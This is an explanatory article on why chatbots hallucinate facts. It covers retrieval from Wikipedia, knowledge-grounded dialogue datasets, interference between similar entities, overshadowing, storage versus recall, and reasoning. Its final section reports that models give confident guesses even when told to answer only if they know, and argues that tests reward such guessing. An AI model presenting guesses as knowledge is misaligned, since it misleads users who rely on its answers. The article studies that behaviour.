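# Facts that chatbots invent from memory, and retrieval from Wikipedia as a remedy

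## What does it mean for a chatbot to invent facts from memory?

A hallucination is a fluent but false statement by a language model, such as the model behind a chatbot. Chatbots hallucinate about real people, places and works, usually in the same confident tone as their correct statements. A common error is to attribute facts about one person or work to a similar one. Retrieval augmentation is a widely used remedy. During the conversation, software searches a text collection such as Wikipedia and adds the passages it finds to the model's input before the model writes its reply.

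*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) gives an early example. It prints the answer that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, gave to a request for information about Kyunghyun Cho, a machine-learning researcher at New York University. According to the answer, Cho was a former Go champion from Korea who had turned to machine learning and worked at Google DeepMind. It credited him with great contributions to generative adversarial networks, a family of image-generating systems, and to U-Net, a network design for picking out regions of medical images, although other researchers invented both. It also listed conference posts and prizes, each with a year, including a best-reviewer award for 2017. Cho told Shuster and colleagues which parts were demonstrably false, and they highlighted those parts in the paper.

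Much of the answer is close to the truth. Cho works on machine learning, and the conferences are real ones in his field. The wording does not distinguish the true claims from the false ones, so a reader who did not know Cho would have had to check every clause. GPT-3's input consisted of a short description of a helpful and friendly AI assistant, an exchange of greetings and the request itself, with no text about Cho to check against. The answer therefore came from parametric memory, the knowledge that a model holds in its trained weights. Researchers call this closed-book answering.

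A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next in a text. To write a reply, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and computes the probabilities again, until it picks a token that marks the end. The program computes the probabilities from the text so far and a very large set of fixed numbers, called parameters or weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them.

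Training sets those numbers. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, give the standard objective for their own system, BlenderBot. For each training example, the procedure adjusts the weights to make this sum smaller:

$$-\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_t$ is the token in position $t$ of the reply that a person wrote, $y_{<t}$ is the part of that reply before it, and $\theta$ is the weights. A token adds about 0.7 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the model gave it one chance in a hundred. BlenderBot's first round of training used 1.5 billion examples from the discussion site Reddit, each a comment together with the thread above it. No term in the sum measures whether a comment is true. A comment with the wrong birth year affects the weights just as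 a comment with the right one does, so the model learns to favour the right year only to the extent that people often wrote it in the training text.

A language model's knowledge is "stored implicitly in the weights", as Shuster and colleagues put it, and the weights used to write about Cho are also used to write about Go players and footballers. The model has no record like a database's, with a field for Cho's employer that anyone could read, correct or see was empty. A fact exists in the weights only as a tendency of some words to follow others. For that reason, models often mix up the facts of two similar entities (an entity is any particular person, place, organisation, work or thing), and one wrong token, such as a digit in a year, can make a true sentence false. *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) calls this way of building chatbots "generate and hope".

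### False statements and unsupported statements

In one test conversation, a user called the footballer Thierry Henry an all-time favourite. BART, a model with 400 million parameters whose training text included Wikipedia, replied that Henry was a great player who was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. Henry is French and was born in 1977, so the claims about his birth year and youth teams are false regardless of what text the model was given.

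A statement can be true and still count as a hallucination. In a conversation between two people about the film *The Social Network*, the supplied Wikipedia passage described how Mark Zuckerberg built a campus website at Harvard and met the Winklevoss twins. One speaker remarked that the film "even has Justin Timberlake in it", which is true but was not in the passage. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) lists this reply as a hallucination because the paper uses the word for anything a reader cannot verify from the supplied passage, "even if it is true in the real world". A clearer name for this is an unsupported statement. A reply can also follow its passage exactly and still be false if the passage is wrong.

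Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the difference into symbols. Let $R$ be a reference text and $c$ a claim in the answer. $R \models c$ means that the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, and $R \models \neg c$ means that the reference contradicts it. Two rules for marking an answer as a hallucination are then:

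$$\text{unsupported:}\quad \exists c:\; R \not\models c$$

$$\text{false:}\quad \exists c:\; R \models \neg c \;\;\text{or}\;\; c \text{ is specific and untrue}$$

Both rules accept a correct answer with no added detail. Both flag a wrong answer that contradicts the reference, and a correct answer with a false detail added. They differ on a correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference, which the first rule counts as a hallucination and the second does not.

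A published hallucination rate can depend on whether it counts false claims or unsupported ones. Valjakka and colleagues, who studied question answering rather than conversation, had a person label the factual correctness of 900 answers, which three small open models gave to 300 questions. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed well (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Every automatic labelling method they tried agreed with the human labels substantially less. Methods that tested for support tended to mark good answers as hallucinations. When another language model judged the answers, telling it to look for false claims instead of unsupported ones improved agreement with the human labels for most combinations of judge and answering model. Software that calculates a hallucination rate by comparing answers with a short reference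 may therefore count many true additions as inventions.

Researchers still disagree about what "hallucination" means. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any content that the source document did not support, and as models began to answer questions without a source, it increasingly came to mean any false claim. Suppose that a model reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, then answers a question about his address by saying that he is fictional and has none. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a question-answering researcher might not, because it is true. The paper proposes that evaluators always state what they treat as the reference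 world, how much of that world the model could see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. It then defines a hallucination as any claim that is false by that stated standard.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) defines a hallucination as a claim that the training data do not support. By this definition, a model that repeats a myth from its training text does not hallucinate.

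Researchers also dispute whether an error must be confident to count as a hallucination. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, would keep the term for confident errors, and treat a wrong answer with an honest hedge as a guess that the reader can weigh. They add that the leading models of 2026 still hallucinate on simple factual questions when they have no outside tools. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, take the same view of confidence and checked how far the field follows it. Of the recent papers they audited with "hallucination" in the title, 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Among 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said that their own work had done so. *HalluScore* (2026),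 a question-answering benchmark, is stricter about some kinds of hedging. It does not count "I don't know" as a hallucination, but it does count an answer that falls back on "many people believe".

The factual sense is the one that matters to someone who asks a chatbot about a footballer. Shuster and colleagues used a similar sense in their dialogue experiments. Their annotators judged whether part of a reply was factually incorrect or "an admixture of ideas", and could mark the reply as unclear if they could not tell.

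### The first tests in conversation

BlenderBot, which Facebook AI Research released in 2020, showed that a chatbot can be pleasant to talk to and still invent facts. Human judges compared its chats with those of Meena, a rival chatbot from Google, and found the best version of BlenderBot more engaging 75% of the time. Compared with chats between two people, they found it more engaging 49% of the time. Yet Roller and colleagues reported that it was "relatively easy to goad" their models into factual errors. When they brought up Wojciech Zaremba, an AI researcher born in Poland, BlenderBot described him as an Italian football player. It described Amon Tobin, a Brazilian electronic musician, as an American singer. A version of BlenderBot that first looked the names up in Wikipedia described both men correctly.

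Such errors were rare in the chats the judges saw, and Roller and colleagues thought the test explained this. Each chat began with "Hi!", ran for about 14 turns and seldom went beyond hobbies and pets, and the bot often changed the subject before a topic became demanding. The bot did make one such error, crediting two survival games, *The Long Dark* and *The Forest*, to the same makers. The judges were asked how engaging and how human the speaker seemed, so a false nationality did not count against the bot unless a judge noticed it.

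To study the problem properly, researchers needed conversations that went into a subject, along with a record of the facts behind them. Dinan and colleagues had already collected some in a dataset called Wizard of Wikipedia. In each conversation, one person plays a curious "apprentice" and the other a knowledgeable "wizard". Before each reply, the wizard sees Wikipedia text that the apprentice cannot see. This text consists of the opening paragraphs of seven articles for each of the last two turns, and the first ten sentences of the article on the starting topic. The wizard clicks on the sentence that the reply will draw on, or on an option for using none, and then writes the reply, with instructions not to parrot the source. A model can later take the wizard's place, and researchers can compare its words with the sentence the human chose. Researchers call this kind of conversation, in which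 replies are meant to rest on supplied or retrieved text, knowledge-grounded dialogue.

The dataset holds 22,311 conversations, with about nine turns each, on 1,365 topics that range from Gouda cheese and commuting to Arnold Schwarzenegger. Dinan and colleagues split the test conversations into a "seen" and an "unseen" part. The seen part has 965 new conversations on 533 topics that also occur in the training conversations. The unseen part has 968 conversations on 58 topics that occur in neither the training nor the validation conversations, so a model cannot have learned facts about them from the wizards in those conversations. It may still have learned about the topics from other training data. The exchange about Thierry Henry comes from the unseen part, for example, but BART had already been trained on Wikipedia before it was trained on the wizards' conversations.

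In *A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations*, Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black (2018) present CMU_DoG, a collection of 4,112 conversations about 30 popular films. The Wikipedia text about each film appeared in four sections, first basic information and then three key scenes. In 2,128 of the conversations, only one speaker could read the text and tried to talk the other into or out of watching the film. In the other 1,984, both speakers could read it.

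The people in these datasets did not keep to their sources either. Dziri and colleagues had two linguists compare 200 human replies from Wizard of Wikipedia with the sentences behind them. The linguists found 19.7% wholly unsupported and another 42.3% partly so. In CMU_DoG, 61.4% were wholly unsupported and 5.1% partly so. Unsupported replies were not necessarily false, and about half of the unsupported material in Wizard of Wikipedia consisted of opinions, feelings and personal experience, which are normal in friendly chat. But a model that learns from these conversations also learns to go beyond its sources. GPT-2, a smaller predecessor of GPT-3, received the right Wikipedia sentence along with the conversation and still went beyond it in 81.2% of its replies. Given a definition of cinematography, it wrote that it was in school for the subject and had been doing photography for over 15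 years.

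## Why does a model give one entity the facts of another?

BlenderBot called the Brazilian musician Amon Tobin an American singer, and GPT-3 credited Kyunghyun Cho with the inventions of other machine-learning researchers. Both claims would have been true of someone else in a similar line of work. One explanation is that a network can store many facts in the same set of numbers, where facts about similar entities interfere with each other.

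### Many facts in one memory

A language model represents a name as a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) treats the recall of a fact as a lookup in an associative memory, a single grid of numbers that stores many pairs of vectors and returns one vector of a pair when given the other. The entity's vector is the key, $k$. The answer's vector, $u$, points in the direction that makes the answer's word more likely to come next.

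The dot product compares two vectors by multiplying them position by position and adding up the products. For vectors of length 1, the result is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The overlap of two keys, $\rho$, is their dot product.

The memory stores one fact as the product $u k^\top$, a grid whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $u_i k_j$. Multiplying the grid by the key gives back the answer, because $(u k^\top)k = u\,(k^\top k) = u$ for a key of length 1. To store more facts, the memory adds their grids together:

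$$W=\sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\,k_x^\top$$

Here $f(x)$ is the stored answer for entity $x$. Reading the memory with the key of one particular entity $q$ gives:

$$W k_q = u_{f(q)} + \sum_{x\neq q}\rho_{xq}\,u_{f(x)}$$

The term before the sum is the right answer. The sum contains the answers of all the other entities, each multiplied by the overlap between that entity's key and the key of $q$. The model scores every candidate answer by comparing its vector with this mixture, then gives the candidate with the highest score.

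If all the keys were at right angles to each other, the sum would be zero and recall would be perfect. But a space of a few thousand dimensions can hold only a few thousand such directions, and the training text mentions far more entities than that. Training also tends to give similar vectors to names that appear in similar sentences, so the vectors for two footballers are likely to overlap more than those for a footballer and a cheese.

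Suppose that a little-known footballer was born in Oslo and a famous one in Paris. The training text mentions the famous player's birthplace more often, so let the memory hold that fact with strength 3 and the other with strength 1. (Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives every fact the same strength, and the different strengths here are only for illustration.) Let both keys have length 1, and let the answer vectors for Oslo and Paris be at right angles. With the little-known player's key, Oslo scores 1 and Paris scores 3 times the overlap:

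| Overlap between the players' keys | Score for Oslo | Score for Paris | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | Oslo (right) |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.2 | Paris (wrong) |

The answer changes at an overlap of one third. With the famous player's key and an overlap of 0.4, Paris scores 3 and Oslo 0.4, so the famous player keeps the right birthplace. Several weaker neighbours can have the same effect as one strong one. Ten other players born in Paris, each with strength 1 and an overlap of 0.15, together give Paris a score of 1.5.

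Everything in this training text is true, and the memory still contains the Oslo fact when it returns Paris. A more specific cue, whose key overlapped less with the famous player's, would retrieve Oslo.

### Teaching a model about invented cities

Kaplan and colleagues tested the effect of overlap on Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5, mainly the version with 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A model acquires most of its knowledge earlier, in a long stage called pretraining.

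They first identified facts the model already knew, such as which country a place is in, by asking each question 20 times, preceded each time by different sample questions. They then trained the model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not, and tested it on other known facts. As the model learned the unknown facts, its accuracy on this test fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. When the training set contained only known facts, its accuracy ended at about 96%.

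The new facts therefore caused the damage, and Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. Training that rewards an answer to every question might have taught the model to guess. The model might have run out of capacity to store facts. Or the new facts might have disturbed what it had stored about similar entities.

To find out, they invented places and assigned each one to a country. In one condition, the names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, they were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both conditions. After it had learned a million city-like names, its accuracy on facts it already knew had fallen 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, the loss was between 0 and 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. A habit of guessing or a lack of room to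 store facts should have done about equal harm in both conditions.

Kaplan and colleagues also made names of intermediate likeness by replacing one or two pieces of each city-like name with pieces of random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the average overlap between the model's vectors for the new names and its vectors for real cities. They then taught it 10,000 facts of each kind:

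| Invented names | Average overlap with real cities | Loss of accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The kind of answer made little difference. At a million facts, scores fell 38 to 41 points with city-like names and about 4 points with random identifiers, whether the "countries" were real names, invented names or random labels.

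The memory formula offers a reason for this pattern. When the model takes one training step on a new entity $n$ with answer $a$, the step adds the grid $\eta\,(u_a-\bar u)\,k_n^\top$ to $W$. Here $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\bar u$ is the average answer vector, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives to the answers. For an older entity $h$, the score of any answer $y$ then changes by:

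$$\eta\; u_y^\top(u_a-\bar u)\;\rho_{nh}$$

So when the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, Greece's score as the location of Milan also rises, in proportion to the overlap between Bergadena and Milan. These changes add up over many new facts, and the model loses an old fact once they exceed the right answer's lead over the next-highest-scoring answer. The model should therefore lose facts with a small lead first. In the experiment with 8,000 unknown facts, accuracy fell by about 21 points on facts that the model had got right only some of the time, and by about 13 points on those it had always got right.

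One remedy they tried also fits this explanation. Fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the model's answer probabilities reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2, while the model still learned the new facts. A penalty on changes to the weights helped much less. The formula suggests that this is because the change in an old entity's answer scores depends on how much the new key overlaps with the old one, while the size of the weight change does not.

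The derivation is heavily simplified. It treats the keys as fixed, although the model's vectors for known places moved during training, about twice as far when the invented places had city-like names as when they had random identifiers. It also assumes that every new fact has a different answer, although the invented places shared a limited set of countries. Kaplan and colleagues use the derivation only to predict which cases will be worse than others. Their accuracy figures count the correct answers the model lost, regardless of what replaced them, so they do not show how often the model gave a city like Milan a country it had just learned for a similar name.

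The fine-tuning results also may not explain ordinary chatbot errors. Fine-tuning adds a burst of new facts to a network that is already trained, whereas pretraining mixes facts about all kinds of entities from the start, which may help the network keep them apart. The experiments are good evidence that learning about one entity can damage knowledge of a similar one, but weaker evidence about the confusions a model already has when pretraining ends.

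### Common facts that displace rarer ones

Kaplan and colleagues varied how alike the entities were. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, varied how often each kind of fact occurred in training. They describe cases in which a prompt sets two conditions, $A$ and $B$, and the model answers as if it had read only one of them:

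$$p(y \mid A, B) \approx p(y \mid A)$$

They call this knowledge overshadowing, and say that $A$ overshadows $B$. Their first examples came from OLMo, an open model whose training text is public, so they could count how often the text mentioned each combination. When they asked OLMo for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. By their count, the training text had 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones. The list also included Fei-Fei Li, a woman, so the count was probably rough. When they asked for famous homosexual marriages, the answer included Barack and Michelle Obama.

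Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, gave a more exact definition. Take two groups of true statements that share some words, $X$. In the popular group, the shared words occur with the distinguishing words $a$ and lead to the answer $Y_a$. In the rare group, they occur with $b$ and lead to $Y_b$. "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day", for example, share the word "Happy". A model that completes "Happy Groundhog" with "Year" has used the popular answer in the rare setting. The relative hallucination rate is:

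$$R=\frac{p(Y_a \mid X, b)}{p(Y_a \mid X, a)}$$

The ratio is the probability that the model gives the popular answer when that answer is wrong, divided by the probability that the model gives it when it is right.

To see what affects this rate, the researchers trained language models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, which let them control exactly how often each statement occurred. They varied one quantity at a time:

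- relative popularity $P$, the number of popular statements divided by the number of rare ones, from 2 to 100
- relative length $L$, the length of the shared and distinguishing words together divided by the length of the distinguishing words, from 1 to 100
- model size $S$, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters

In each case the rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the quantity. For popularity, the law is:

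$$R(P)=\alpha\,\log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the data. The laws for length and size have the same form. Going from a ratio of 10 to 1 to a ratio of 20 to 1 therefore adds as much to the rate as going from 50 to 1 to 100 to 1. The law can only hold over a limited range, since the logarithm grows without end and a probability does not. In the 2024 experiments on random sequences, Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, had already reached 100% at a ratio of 100 to 1.

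Zhang and colleagues then used the lines they had fitted to random sequences to predict the error rates of models fine-tuned on made-up facts in ordinary English. The tasks covered times, places, gender, negation and several kinds of reasoning. The predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate on average, so if the actual rate were 50%, the prediction would typically be about 46% or 54%. In the 2024 paper, Llama-2-7B had a relative hallucination rate of 51% on questions about where an event took place when the popular condition was 10 times as common as the rare one, and 74% when it was 100 times as common. For Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, the rates were 30% and 60%.

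The effects of popularity and length are consistent with a memory whose keys overlap. Popularity corresponds to strength in the footballer example, and shared wording corresponds to overlap. As a rough illustration, suppose that the key for a prompt were the sum of its word vectors, scaled to length 1, and that the word vectors were at right angles to each other. Two seven-word prompts that differed in one word would then have an overlap of 6/7, or about 0.86. A popular fact would need to be only about 1.2 times as strong as a rare one to displace it.

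The effect of model size is harder to explain by interference. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, more dimensions mean less interference, yet the larger models in these tests made more of these errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training text more efficiently and so absorb rare statements into common patterns.

They also found examples in much larger models. Yi Tay and colleagues wrote the paper *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, but when DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, was asked who wrote it, it named Kaplan. This was Jared Kaplan, first author on a better-known paper on scaling laws, not the Kaplan of the invented cities. Such cases fit the definition, but they do not test the law, because outsiders cannot count how often each fact occurs in these models' training text. Even with open training text, a count has to cover every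 way people might have phrased a fact.

An overshadowed fact may still be in the weights. In the 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues removed words from a prompt to find those that had little influence on the output. They then lowered the score of each candidate answer according to how likely it was without those words. With no further training, this raised the share of exactly right answers on random sequences from 21.6% to 49.5% for Mistral-7B, an open model. A model cannot guess a random sequence, so the weights must have held many of the rare answers that its usual output missed.

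### The right subject with the wrong fact

A model can also mix up two facts about the same entity, for example by giving a person's place of birth as their place of work. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found that this was by far the more common error in a small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models.

Their network had a single layer and learned random facts about 4,096 subjects. Each subject had 16 relations, similar to "birthplace" or "occupation", and each relation had one of 4,096 possible answers. Because the facts were random, the network could not work out any of them from the others and had to memorise all 65,536.

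Ravfogel and colleagues propose that each subject's vector contains all 16 of its answers, added together, and that the rest of the network picks out the one that fits the relation in the question. In the footballer example, by contrast, the facts are in the grid $W$ and the entity's vector is only a cue. To test the proposal, they trained a network, froze everything except the subject vectors, and calculated new vectors for a new set of facts. The frozen part gave many of the new answers correctly without further training, so it had learned a general way of selecting answers.

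The proposal also implies that in a network with too few dimensions, the 16 answers in a vector should blur together and cause two kinds of error. The network may give another of the same subject's answers, or it may confuse neighbours, by giving either the answer of a subject with a similar vector or an answer whose own vector is close to that of the right one. In networks with 24, 32 and 48 dimensions, these two kinds made up 84% to 89% of all errors. Between 78% and 84% of errors were another answer for the same subject, and about 3% were the answer of a neighbouring subject.

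With 48 dimensions, the network answered 59% of questions correctly. When it was wrong, the right answer typically ranked third among all 4,096 candidates, so the right information was usually present but slightly too weak to put that answer first.

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained networks whose subject vectors stayed at their random starting values, which forced the networks to store the facts elsewhere. At similar accuracy, only 39% of these networks' errors were another answer for the same subject, compared with 84% for the network that could adjust the vectors. Answers from neighbouring subjects fell to 0.5% of errors, close to chance. Random 256-dimensional vectors hardly overlap, so this comparison is not evidence against the idea that similar entities have overlapping keys in a model's memory.

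Only about 3% of the network's wrong answers came from one of the ten nearest subjects, though this was 11 to 13 times the 0.24% expected by chance. But the experiment used random facts, which removed most of what makes real people easy to confuse. Two real footballers share an occupation, a vocabulary and often a club, while the experiment's subjects had nothing in common beyond chance. All the facts were also equally frequent, so none could overshadow another. We therefore cannot infer from the low figure how often a chatbot confuses similar people. The result does show that a wrong birthplace or date need not come from someone else's biography.

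Ravfogel and colleagues found that, in five pretrained language models, a simple linear formula could often recover facts about a person, company or building from the model's internal vector for the name. Real models therefore carry such facts in their vectors too, but it is still unknown whether they also select answers the way the small network did.

### Citations that merge several works

Mixed-up facts are especially easy to trace in citations because a reader can check each part separately. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science. The model had no search tool, so it answered from parametric memory alone, and the prompt told it to leave a field empty if it was unsure. Niimi checked the 100 citations by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had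 some wrong details, and 17 matched no real paper.

Some of the wrong citations combined parts of real ones. When Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing method that ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy, it cited a paper that does not exist. Two of the authors' surnames came from one real publication and the beginning of the title came from another. The journal was also real, but GPT-4.1 invented the rest of the title and the page numbers.

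GPT-4.1 also mixed up papers on generative adversarial networks. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and other researchers wrote surveys with similar titles. The model credited Goodfellow and most of his co-authors with a paper titled "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", and gave it the journal of the 2020 paper but the year 2023.

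When a model's citation matched a real paper, it was generally more accurate the more often that paper had been cited (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count). Niimi found nearly perfect records from about 1,250 citations upwards. The 2020 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues was an exception, with 19,612 citations. The memory formula allows for such exceptions because popularity protects a fact from rarer neighbours but not from several that are just as popular. If the right title has strength 3, and two similar papers of strength 3 share a different wording and each have an overlap of 0.6, the wrong wording scores 3.6, against 3 for the right title. Niimi similarly compares the model to associative memories, in which similar patterns can merge into one that matches none of them, but presents this as an analogy, not as proof of what happens inside the model.

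Other errors in the citations had a different cause. GPT-4.1 got the title and first author right more often as a paper's citation count rose, but its accuracy on the year was almost unrelated to the count. Niimi suggests that the model fills in a year when research on the topic was active, which it could do from a general impression of the field, without needing to take the year from any particular paper.

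### Facts that a model holds but does not recall

A wrong answer does not show whether the model had not stored the right one or had stored it but could not recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, designed a question-answering test to distinguish these cases. They asked 13 models from Google and OpenAI ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight attempts per question.

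To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia text that came before the fact, usually about 100 words that didn't include the answer, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on at least one of the two tasks. To check whether the model could recall the fact, they asked about it without the text, in two wordings and in both directions. For example, a model should be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) and which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. They counted the fact as recalled only if the model was right more than half the time on all four questions.

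GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models at the time, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this measure. But the leading models failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when they had to answer immediately. When they could first write out intermediate reasoning, which Calderon and colleagues call thinking, they still failed to recall 11% to 12%.

The gap between what the model had stored and what it could recall was widest for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It could immediately recall 84.6% of the stored facts in the popular group and 63.3% in the obscure one. Many errors about little-known people may therefore concern facts the model has stored in its weights.

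Two further results support this interpretation. Most models did worse when a question reversed the order in which Wikipedia mentioned the two entities, but in a multiple-choice test the reversed questions were no harder than those in the original order, so the models could often recognise an answer that they failed to produce. In models built for thinking, thinking led to correct answers for 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall immediately, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts that they had not stored. If thinking mainly improved the models' guesses, it should have helped more evenly across the two groups of facts.

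The test makes the gap between storage and recall look larger than a simpler test would, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but counted as recalled only if the model answered all four questions correctly. A hundred words of context may also let a model infer some answers, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. The facts came only from Wikipedia, which model developers are especially likely to include in their training text.

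Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why thinking helps with simple questions that need no chain of reasoning, using models whose thinking could be switched on or off. In one example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, for the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking, it wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking, it listed the kings and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then switched thinking off again and supplied the facts from that list, without the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. The model still answered correctly. When they replaced the list with meaningless text of similar length, it named Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, the seventh king.

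This last answer gives one king the place of another, just as a chatbot might give one footballer the birthplace of another. The right name was still in the weights, and a list of related facts was enough for the model to recall it. Across 2,000 questions from two test sets, such lists helped more than meaningless text of similar length, though that helped somewhat too. Without any reasoning, the model's accuracy was 20.6% on one set and 45.7% on the other. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." over and over, accuracy rose to 26.2% and 55.4%. More steps of computation before the answer apparently help a model retrieve a fact, even when the added text is meaningless.

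When a model recalls related facts, it may also get those wrong. On the first set, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On the second, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably produce more errors in both the reasoning and the final answer, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

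Models do not always make the best use of thinking, either. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) gave four reasoning models general-knowledge questions with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. They found that the models reasoned in the way that best brought out their knowledge only when given this instruction, and that further training that rewarded correct answers could improve their recall.

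### Telling the explanations apart

Interference between similar entities and failure to recall a stored fact can be two descriptions of the same error. In the footballer example, the memory still holds the Oslo fact, but Paris scores higher. The text that Calderon and colleagues supplied before a fact may work by making the cue more specific, as a key with less overlap would. Kaplan and colleagues accept that their fine-tuning may have made some old facts harder to recall without erasing them.

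If a fact is missing from the model altogether, neither the original context nor a list of possible answers should help much, except by making a guess easier. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models lacked few facts from Wikipedia, while the small models they tested lacked many more. The same wrong birthplace might therefore be a failure of recall in a large model and a missing fact in a small one.

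The best evidence that similarity itself matters is Kaplan and colleagues' series of invented names. The damage grew with the overlap, even though the number of new facts, the type of question and the training procedure were the same in all four conditions. A general difficulty in recalling facts would not produce that pattern. But similarity does not readily explain why a model can connect Oasis with the Boardwalk in one direction and not the other, since both questions involve the same two entities.

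The wrong answers would be the most direct evidence about confusion between entities. If interference is the cause, they should be facts about similar, usually better-known entities more often than expected by chance. Niimi's merged citations and the seventh king of Nepal fit this pattern, but they are individual examples. Ravfogel and colleagues classified every error, but only for random facts in a very small network. Calderon and colleagues measured how often models failed to recall a fact, but not whose facts they gave instead. A study of real people could combine the two methods by collecting cases in which a model gives one person a fact that belongs to a similar one, then supplying the text that normally precedes the right fact. If the model then answered correctly, it had stored the right fact, and the other person's fact had displaced it. Otherwise, it had probably never learned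 the right fact or had lost it.

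## Why does the model answer when it does not know?

A chatbot that mixes up two footballers would do less harm if it said it was unsure, but chatbots often don't, even when asked to. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

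Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that a model answers when it does not know because pretraining produces a model that guesses, and the tests that developers use afterwards reward guessing.

### Errors from error-free text

False sentences in the training text cause some hallucinations, but a pretrained model would make errors even if every sentence were true. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing writing a text with judging whether a given text is valid.

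Let $V$ be the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible but false ones. The training text is a sample from a distribution $p$ that contains only valid texts. The model learns its own distribution, $\hat p$, and its error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability that it gives to $E$. In the judging task, half of the texts come from $p$ and half are random members of $E$. The model can serve as the judge: it accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of false texts. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the judge's error rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then:

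$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and their total probability under $p$.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the judge can fail. A false text that the judge accepts makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the judging task, but the model writes it with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as much. Valid texts that the judge rejects, with total probability $m$ under $p$, add $m/2$ to its error rate. A calibrated model also gives a total probability of about $m$ to all the texts the judge rejects. It gives each of them a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the valid ones take up at most $|V|/|E|$ of that total, and the rest falls on false texts.

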